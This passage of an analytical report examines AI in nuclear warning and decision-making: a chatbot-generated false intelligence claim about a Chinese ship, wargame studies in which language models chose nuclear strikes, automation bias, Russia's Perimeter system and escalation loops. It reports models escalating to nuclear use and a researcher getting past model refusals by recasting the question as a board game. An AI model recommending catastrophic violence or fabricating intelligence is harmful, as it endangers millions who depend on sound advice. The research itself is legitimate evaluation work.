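To avoid relying on luck, the board wanted analysts to set out several explanations and estimate how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they had given propaganda an 80% chance and real fear a 20% chance, and had rated the harm of wrongly dismissing propaganda at 1 and of wrongly dismissing real fear at 10. The expected harm would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for dismissing propaganda and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for dismissing real fear, so leaders should guard against the possibility of real fear even though it is less likely. A forecasting program could present its results in this form,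 which would be far more useful to a leader than a single rating of 45.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an AI chatbot had produced its central claim, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September. The story relies on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and the regional special operations command did not respond to CNN's questions.

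According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and halted the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

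The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first, because in the usual format the chatbot's claim looked like something analysts had already checked. A colleague who saw the same claim in a chat window would probably have asked how the chatbot knew. NORAD's officers had a similar problem in 1979, when simulated data appeared on their live screens and looked exactly like a real warning.

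One of CNN's sources said that the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and even a forced boarding would have left both governments time to talk. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran and an inspection found none. But AI greatly reduces the work needed to produce a polished report, so the number of reports that need checking can grow faster than the number of people checking them. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

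The incident did not involve nuclear command, but false intelligence could still affect nuclear warning. If a false report persuaded officers that they were in a crisis, they would trust an alarm much more, as in the earlier worked example, even though the real danger had not changed.

### Language models in simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship incident was summarising intelligence, but researchers have also tested how language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, choose between peace and war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let five models, all now obsolete, control eight invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Few such tests had been done before, according to a policy brief from Stanford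 HAI, the university's AI institute.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

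| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting each model's game against itself as two. The last column therefore represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Tactical weapons here are those used against forces in the disputed area, and strategic strikes are those that hit the enemy's homeland.

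The study's most quoted figure, 95%, has caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats. Payne applies it both to games where the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and to games where at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Both can be correct, because 20 of the 21 games is 95%. In one game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling, so tactical weapons could have been used in the other 20.

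Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly.

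The games also tested how well the models forecast their opponents' moves. Without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. With a deadline, some forecasts failed when accuracy mattered most. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 ended the game with a nuclear strike. The advisory board had warned of much the same error after the war scare, writing that analysts who seek a single strong conclusion tend to underestimate the possibility of change.

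### What the models were asked to do

Payne's rules included random accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew. The LessWrong essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents, about 7% of all actions, and objects that the published totals mix them with deliberate choices. This is a good objection to the last column of the table, because both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents and only Gemini's was a choice. It is a weaker objection to the finding that models readily used nuclear weapons, because in one of those two accidents GPT-5.2 had itself chosen an "expanded nuclear campaign".

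The scenarios also encouraged aggression. In some, the model's country was in decline or had an opportunity that might not come again. The game tracked territory and always produced a winner, and a nuclear strike could secure the win. A model playing to win has no reason to weigh the millions of deaths a human leader would have to consider, unless the rules or its training provide one. Payne's explanations include a lack of human fear and the influence of Cold War writings in the training data, but the experiment cannot separate these from the effect of the rules.

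*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made the incentive to launch even stronger. Nine models each advised a country whose leaders expected to win and whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Each model was run 30 times for every combination of three situations and four languages, or 3,240 runs in total across the nine models.

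In one situation, the country was already winning and did not need to launch. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in every run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised Sonnet's rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about the atomic bombings carries stronger moral associations. This is plausible but untested. The explanation matters less to buyers of such a system than the fact that an instruction unrelated to strategy more than doubled the launch rate.

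The experiment closest to real advice had the lowest rate of nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 questions, which each model answered five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

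GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the task.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country by choosing from five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play a leader in a long game | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Play a leader with limited time to win | 100% of appearances |
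| Touchent | Advise a country that cannot suffer retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

The way nuclear use is counted explains part of the difference, because a long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If the chance is 1% per decision, the chance of at least one use in 20 turns is 18%, close to Payne's figure for games without a deadline. But even a 2% chance per decision would lead to nuclear use in only about 20% of games with a deadline, which last 11 turns on average. The rules, prompts and scenarios must therefore account for most of the range from under 2% to 100%.

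None of this later work exactly replicates Payne's study. The nearest may be a wargame in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and over several turns they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. This surprised League and Dawson, who had expected escalation because of the earlier studies, and they gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks criticises the sweeping claims commentators have based on Payne's results, and notes that his own account is more careful.

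### From playing a leader to advising one

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions. When a model plays a leader, the simulation carries out its choice automatically, but a model's advice goes to a person who may reject it and has other advisers. These experiments did not include that person, so they cannot show how often a bad recommendation would lead to a bad decision.

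They also lack a good human comparison. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. That game had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results do not show whether experienced officials would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models.

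Inconsistent advice may be a more immediate problem for decision support than a preference for escalation. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, a model asked the same question five times gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, a share that ranged from 13% for Gemini to 42% for DeepSeek. An official who asked once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that another run might contradict it.

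Some of this variation came from a setting that lets a model's answers vary at random. An operator could make the answers more consistent by turning it down, but that would mostly hide how evenly balanced the options were. Running the question many times and showing how often each answer came up would be more informative. A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent and recommended nuclear use most often.

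The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers on average) than when advising the United States (about 10%). The gap could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine. Doctrine did appear in some answers, with a quarter of a sample for China mentioning its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but hardly changed it for most other models. An aide who drafts the question can therefore influence the answer without intending to.

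### How people treat a machine's advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested automation bias in a security setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most experience.

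If warning officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at spotting its errors by moving them from distrust to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, and measured their familiarity with AI rather than their skill at the task. Warning officers may know a lot about missiles but very little about machine learning.

Medical experiments provide better evidence on the effect of skill. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced group 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists rated most scans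 incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

Those figures are a reason to be cautious about counting a person as an independent check. In the earlier example, a second independent sensor repeated only one in 3,650 of the first sensor's false alarms. A person who rejected 46% of those false alarms would let 54% through. Officers might do much better, particularly if they can see the raw sensor data, but a government would have to measure how well they do.

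Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure seemed to make these reversals more serious, because the experts relied more heavily on the bad advice, but it did not make them more common.

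Because the experts gave an estimate before they saw the AI's answer, the researchers could tell when the advice changed an expert's mind. A warning centre could likewise ask officers to record a quick judgement before they see the AI's answer. This would preserve some independence and leave evidence for later training, but it would take seconds that the centre may not have.

### The case for more time and more options

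Supporters of decision-support software expect it to give leaders more time to think and to speed up decisions, as Strategic Command wants. If a president has at most ten minutes to decide and aides need four of them to assemble reports, software that assembles the reports in one minute leaves nine minutes for discussion instead of six.

When Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, a program that searched launch notices and displayed Norway's notice beside the radar track could have given officers an innocent explanation within seconds. Using AI this way is much safer than using it to predict intentions, because an officer can read the notice and check the date and launch site.

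Software might also widen the choice of responses beyond the president's book of prepared plans. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence that models can suggest responses that are not on a fixed list. When they repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. Their 40 proposals mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for instance diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one included a nuclear element. Experts judged that 28 matched what the same model usually recommended. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force.

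Both benefits can disappear in practice. A government that saves three minutes on paperwork may shorten its procedures by the same amount, leaving the leader no more time than before. More options also take longer to read. In nine minutes, a president could spend three minutes on each of three options, but less than half a minute on each of twenty.

Military planners can avoid much of this trade-off by using the same tools before a crisis. They could generate unusual options over several months, test how the recommendations change with the wording of the question, and have specialists check every factual claim. The president would then receive a short list of options that people had already examined. During an alert, the software would only need to find the relevant options and the latest evidence.

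## Automatic retaliation and the stability of deterrence

Software that saves time helps a president who survives the first minutes of an attack. Soviet planners also prepared for an attack that killed the country's leaders or cut them off from its missiles. Their system, Perimeter, exists to retaliate after such an attack. Western writers usually call it the "Dead Hand", and many cite it as proof that a government once let a machine decide on nuclear war. People who worked on the system disagree about whether a machine was ever given that decision.

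### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is normally off. In a crisis, the General Staff, the country's top military command, switches it on. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the steps, drawing on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details. The General Staff sends a radio station in the Moscow military district part of the unlock codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles. The station can then put together a valid launch order without further contact.

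Equipment at the station registers a break in communications with the General Staff and detects nuclear explosions nearby. David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, said in an interview published by Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers sit in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. They have the authority to retaliate once they establish that the switch is on, that all lines to the Kremlin and the commanders are dead, and that seismic and other evidence shows nuclear strikes.

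They retaliate by launching command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. Blair writes that launch sites as far as 600 miles away receive the order from a buried low-frequency antenna. The rockets then fly over the country's missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting signals that launch the nuclear missiles without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test of this relay. A command rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site sent a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the rockets worked but much weaker evidence about the sensors, because it included no nuclear explosion for them to detect.

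Leaders could also use the command rockets without the sensors. Rijmenants (2010), in *Dead Hand Revealed*, summarises an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, who described two ways to launch them. Leaders could order the launch themselves if they detected an attack and had no time for normal procedures. They could also unblock a no-fire mechanism and leave the launch to sensors that register a flash, a seismic shock, radiation or a change in air density. The existence of command rockets therefore does not prove that the automatic trigger exists.

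### Whether the trigger was ever automatic

The main testimony is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that a system then in place would "automatically launch all missiles remaining in our arsenal" even if every leader and command centre was gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off. Korobushin replied that the system was not on, and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

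Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then apparently chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". According to Surikov, Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had described the trigger to Hines as a working system.

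One of them may be wrong, or they may have been describing different things. Even if officers in a bunker released the command rockets, nobody at the missile silos would have to push a button. Both records are summaries that the interviewers wrote from notes, and they could easily have omitted that distinction.

A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on doctrine, supports Surikov. He said that the Soviets had looked into automatic systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable" (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). But several others in the same interviews said that the military did deploy the automatic trigger, for use only in crises.

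Much of the remaining disagreement is about the crew's role. In Blair's account, a small team only carries out "certain mechanical procedures". In Hoffman's account, the officers are the safeguard, and Soviet planners drew up a version without them but dropped it because they thought it too risky. An officer with a three-item checklist has little to judge, but he can refuse. The Soviet system probably kept people in the bunker, so "semi-automatic" describes it better than "doomsday machine".

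The United States dealt with the same fear differently. Blair (2014) writes that American presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, while Soviet leaders wanted all control at the top, so they rejected such delegation and chose to automate retaliation. According to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, the United States also had command rockets, but someone still had to actively decide to use them.

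### Perimeter today

Perimeter is almost certainly still in service. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that it existed and was on combat duty. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, said in a 2018 interview that it worked and that Russia had improved it (translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, on the blog Russian Defense Policy, 2018). The same blog carries a retired colonel's claim that Russia took the system off duty in June 1995, but Karakayev's statement is later and more authoritative.

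Interest revived in September 2026, when the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published documents about a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Esina's *Russia Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, says the reporters used procurement records showing large deliveries of building materials to the site between 2018 and 2024. Many outlets wrote that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports the main objection, from Pavel Podvig, who argues that Russia could not reactivate a system it had never taken out of service.

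In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) accepts that Russia recently finished a major upgrade of the site but sees no sign that it changed how Russian command works. He considers a command post that can survive an attack a normal part of any nuclear force. The upgrade fits earlier policy. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep improving nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today".

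In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Khodorkovsky (2026) reports that one of Perimeter's developers says modernisation has made it possible to launch without the final human decision, once the system is on in the relevant mode. The claim rests on that one developer, and Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of Putin. It also describes what the equipment can do, not what officers have orders to do, and Russia could have fitted an automatic mode without ever planning to use it.

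| Element | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Command rockets that relay launch orders | Blair, Korobushin and Kataev; the 1984 test | Well attested |
| Off in peacetime, on in a crisis | Blair, Korobushin and Kataev | Well attested |
| Sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Most accounts, with different lists of sensors | Well attested as a design |
| Launch with no human decision, Soviet period | Korobushin for; Surikov, Danilevich and Hoffman against | Disputed, probably false |
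| Launch with no human decision, today | One developer, through Khodorkovsky | Unconfirmed |
| Control by AI software | Unconfirmed information that Ryabikhin mentions | No good evidence |

The last row has attracted the most legend. Checking whether a switch is on, communications are silent and explosions have been detected requires no machine learning, and engineers could build a system to do it with 1980s electronics.

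### Does certain retaliation buy time?

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that a leader who knows missiles will be launched even if he dies has less reason to launch on warning. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quotes the reasoning from the leader's side: "If I'm wiped out, I know there will be retaliation." He can therefore wait, and avoid launching in response to a false alarm, such as one caused by a flock of geese.

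The well-documented false alarms from 1960 to 1995 support this argument, because none of them involved a nuclear explosion or cut a leader's communications. A government that had switched on a system like Perimeter in response to any of them would have waited, seen no explosions and switched it off. A nuclear explosion is far better evidence of a real attack than any satellite or radar warning.

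The main objection is that a mistake could not be undone, because nobody can recall a missile. The three conditions are also less independent than they look. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could shake the ground, give off light and radiation and cut the lines to the Kremlin all at once. That would meet every condition except that the system be switched on. The sensors would not identify who was responsible, so the missiles could hit a country that had done nothing. Korobushin's answer about earthquakes shows how much depends on keeping the system off, but leaders would turn it on in a crisis. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis.

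Perimeter probably did not make Soviet leaders willing to wait either. Podvig says that since the early 1970s Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, but Blair says the Soviet Union both automated retaliation and adopted launch on warning. Korobushin's own figures support Blair's account. He said that radar confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, that an order reached every launch site in 13 seconds and that missiles were ready in 60 seconds. Even if the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the missiles could launch almost three minutes before impact, and he said the forces were built to do this. Surikov went further and told Hines that well-informed officials did not trust Soviet forces to survive a first strike, so they preferred to strike first in a crisis.

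Asked in an interview whether Perimeter guaranteed retaliation, Yesin said that by the time it activated, Russia could launch only the few missiles that had survived. He wanted Russia to plan for a pre-emptive strike if the United States put new missiles in Europe. Perimeter protects the order to launch but not the missiles, so it cannot reassure a general who expects to lose most of them.

### A Dead Hand for the United States

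In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that America needed its own dead hand, and in a later article they argued that it needed one more than ever. They warned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack and respond. In their view, an AI-based system with responses chosen in advance would make retaliation certain, and an enemy who knew that would not attack.

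The proposal could mean either of two very different systems. One would wait for explosions and the loss of the president, as Perimeter does. The other would act on warning data before anything landed, which seems to be what the concern about shrinking decision time requires. This second system would inherit every weakness of the warning system. If false alarms occurred once a decade, as in the earlier worked example, and the system fired on a single sensor, it would have about a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake in its first year.

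Requiring two independent sensors to agree would greatly reduce the risk of retaliating against a false alarm. A system that waits to detect nuclear explosions before retaliating makes fewer errors, but it also adds less to deterrence, because missile submarines could survive an attack that killed the American president, and a successor or a commander with delegated authority could still give them orders. The case for automation is weakest for countries with many submarines at sea, such as the United States.

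### Automated threats

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack, but a government could also use it to get its way in a crisis. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Strategists compare a crisis between two such states to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other has done the same. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have a similar effect.

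Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in *Delegating Destruction* with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. One group read that Putin would decide whether to launch. Another read that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

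| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
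| Did it make an accident seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one, but between 42% and 47% supported defying Putin in either case. That study used strong wording, saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the phrase from the later two studies, which may be why the effect on support faded in the second.

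Oddly, MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from an unprecedented machine. Some MPs may also have guessed the purpose of the comparison because each saw both versions, although the researchers cite work showing that this design is usually sound.

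Schwartz and Horowitz call their own evidence "somewhat inconsistent" in the study. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, they write more confidently that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but only the first study clearly found both. The experiment also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting anyone to believe it. A real government would have to prove that it had turned the machine on and could not quickly turn it off. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter so secret that it could hardly have frightened anyone, which suggests that the system's main purpose was to ensure retaliation, not to threaten.

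The country making the threat also faces a risk that the survey could suggest only indirectly. The AI in the scenario launches in response to early-warning data, so a false alarm could cause an accidental launch. If false alarms occurred once a decade, the chance of an accidental launch during a month-long crisis would be about 0.8%. If aircraft and missile movements across the region made false alarms ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 8%. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they want governments to prepare for a rival that might be tempted to adopt one.

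### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Much of the fear behind these proposals is about losing the weapons themselves. A state's ability to retaliate depends heavily on missiles that it carries on trucks or hides in submarines so that an enemy cannot find them. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) think that machine learning could in principle help an attacker search large amounts of data for these missiles, and that unmanned vessels could follow submarines. They also argue that a state which doubts its ability to retaliate will accept riskier automation. It might let machines handle more of the launch procedure or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. A leader who fears a coup by his own officers has another reason to automate, because automation lets a few trusted people control the whole force.

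A mobile launcher can move before a warhead arrives, so finding it once is not enough. If a truck can drive at 40 km an hour and the attacker's missile takes 30 minutes to land, the truck could be anywhere within 20 km by then, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys trucks within 5 km, the attacker needs at least 16 to cover that area. With a ten-minute flight, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres, and two or three warheads might be enough. These numbers are invented, and real trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes the attacker's job easier. But the example shows why a better image classifier helps only if the attacker also gets fresh images often and can strike fast or redirect weapons in flight.

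The attacker also has to find nearly every launcher. If a strike has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6%. At 99% each, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which would not hold if a flaw in the defender's camouflage exposed them all or a flaw in the attacker's software caused it to miss them all.

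There is little public evidence of how well anyone can track a rival's mobile missiles today, partly because a state that could do so would keep quiet about it. The best-known wartime test was the 1991 Gulf War, when American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks with almost complete control of the air. Later reviews could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. Satellites and image analysis have improved enormously since then, so the episode is better evidence of how hard the problem is than of what is possible now.

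The most detailed argument that AI could solve it is a forecast, pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* In its scenario, set in the mid-2030s, either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI and uses it to make satellites, sensors and interceptors far cheaper. Once the lead was large enough, the attacker might need two to five years to build what it required. The essay's assumptions about software progress already look too slow, because AI systems now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Building and launching thousands of satellites is much less likely to happen faster than the essay assumes.

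Tracking matters less in that forecast than it might seem, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, where a surprise attack in peacetime could hit them. The attacker would still have to find a few submarines, and would need missile defences to stop whatever survived. Existing defences are far too weak for that. By the essay's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If five surviving missiles carried four warheads each, the United States could fire two interceptors at each of the 20 warheads, but would stop them all only about 1% of the time.

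Defenders can respond quite cheaply by sending launchers out of garrison, digging tunnels, building decoys and keeping more submarines at sea. If every real launcher has nine convincing decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart needs ten times as many warheads. Methods that researchers have tried on vehicles and radar images to fool classifiers would also help a defender. According to the forecast, a country with better AI will keep overcoming such measures, but that depends on its lead lasting, and the defender needs to save only a few missiles.

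The upgrade of Kosvinsky Kamen fits the idea that fear changes how a state organises its forces. The nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis, whom Esina quotes, thinks that Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. But if Podvig is right that the principles of command are unchanged, Russia responded to that worry by strengthening a bunker, which is much safer than letting a machine launch. Letting a machine launch becomes more tempting when the missiles themselves are in danger. A state that expects to lose nearly all its missiles in the first strike gains nothing from a system that waits for explosions, so it has a reason to launch sooner.

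### Two warning systems that respond to each other

Sending launchers out of garrison protects them, but it also looks like preparation for an attack. A rival's warning software may react by recommending a higher alert, which the first state's software then detects. Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side responds. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Each side's alert level is a base, which reflects its own worries, plus a multiple of the other side's level:

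first side's level = base₁ + (m × second side's level)

second side's level = base₂ + (n × first side's level)

Putting the second equation into the first and rearranging gives the level at which the first side settles:

first side's level = (base₁ + m × base₂) ÷ (1 − m × n)

The levels settle only when the product of the two multiples is below 1. If the first side has a base of 1, the second has a base of 0, and both multiples are 0.8, the first side settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. The second settles at 0.8 times that, about 2.2, although it had no worries of its own. If both multiples are 1.1, every full round of reactions multiplies a disturbance by 1.21.

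| Full rounds of reaction | First side's level, multiples of 0.8 | First side's level, multiples of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 34.0 |

Alert levels stop rising once every bomber is ready and every submarine is at sea, so in practice the right-hand column means that both sides go to their highest alert. With multiples of 0.8, only about a tenth of a false alarm's effect is left after five rounds. With multiples of 1.1, the effect has more than doubled by then, even if the fault lasted only a minute.

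Faster software gives people less time to notice that the levels aren't settling, though it doesn't change whether they settle. Ten full rounds take ten days if human staffs need a day for each, but an hour and 40 minutes if software needs ten minutes for each.

Self-optimising systems create a particular difficulty because the product depends on both multiples, and each government can test only its own software. A system with a multiple of 0.95 might pass every trial, and two such systems would settle, though at a level of about 10. If each side then retrained its system to miss fewer signs of attack and both multiples rose to 1.05, the levels would no longer settle, even though neither side's engineers would have seen anything alarming in their own tests.

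Either side can stop this loop by responding weakly enough. If one side's multiple is 1.1, the levels still settle as long as the other's is below about 0.9, and if the other's is 0, the loop ends at once. American officers did roughly that during Able Archer in 1983, when they left the Soviet alert unanswered. A person can interrupt the loop by asking whether the other side is only reacting to something his own side has just done. A program will not check this unless someone has given it the data. Governments can also call each other to explain an exercise or a test.

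These interruptions work only if they come before the alert level changes. Ryabikhin describes a Russian warning system that moves from one threat level to the next automatically. An operator can argue on a separate channel that the information is wrong, but this does not delay the message. The system's designers removed a planned visual channel for operators because they believed that experts had written the algorithm and an officer under stress would do worse. The first person able to stop the loop may therefore be a commander or a political leader, who knows less about the sensors and has other reasons to be afraid.

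Perimeter requires nuclear explosions to set it off, so a rising alert alone would not do so. An automated threat like the one in the Estonia scenario would be much more dangerous, because strike aircraft taking off to escape an attack could trigger it.

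## Human control: promises, laws and reviews

When governments promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, they mostly mean that no machine will launch the weapons by itself. They have made several such promises since 2022, none of them a treaty. But the known work on machine learning mostly affects the warnings and advice that leaders receive before they decide, so it matters whether the promises cover these too.

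### Promises and laws since 2022

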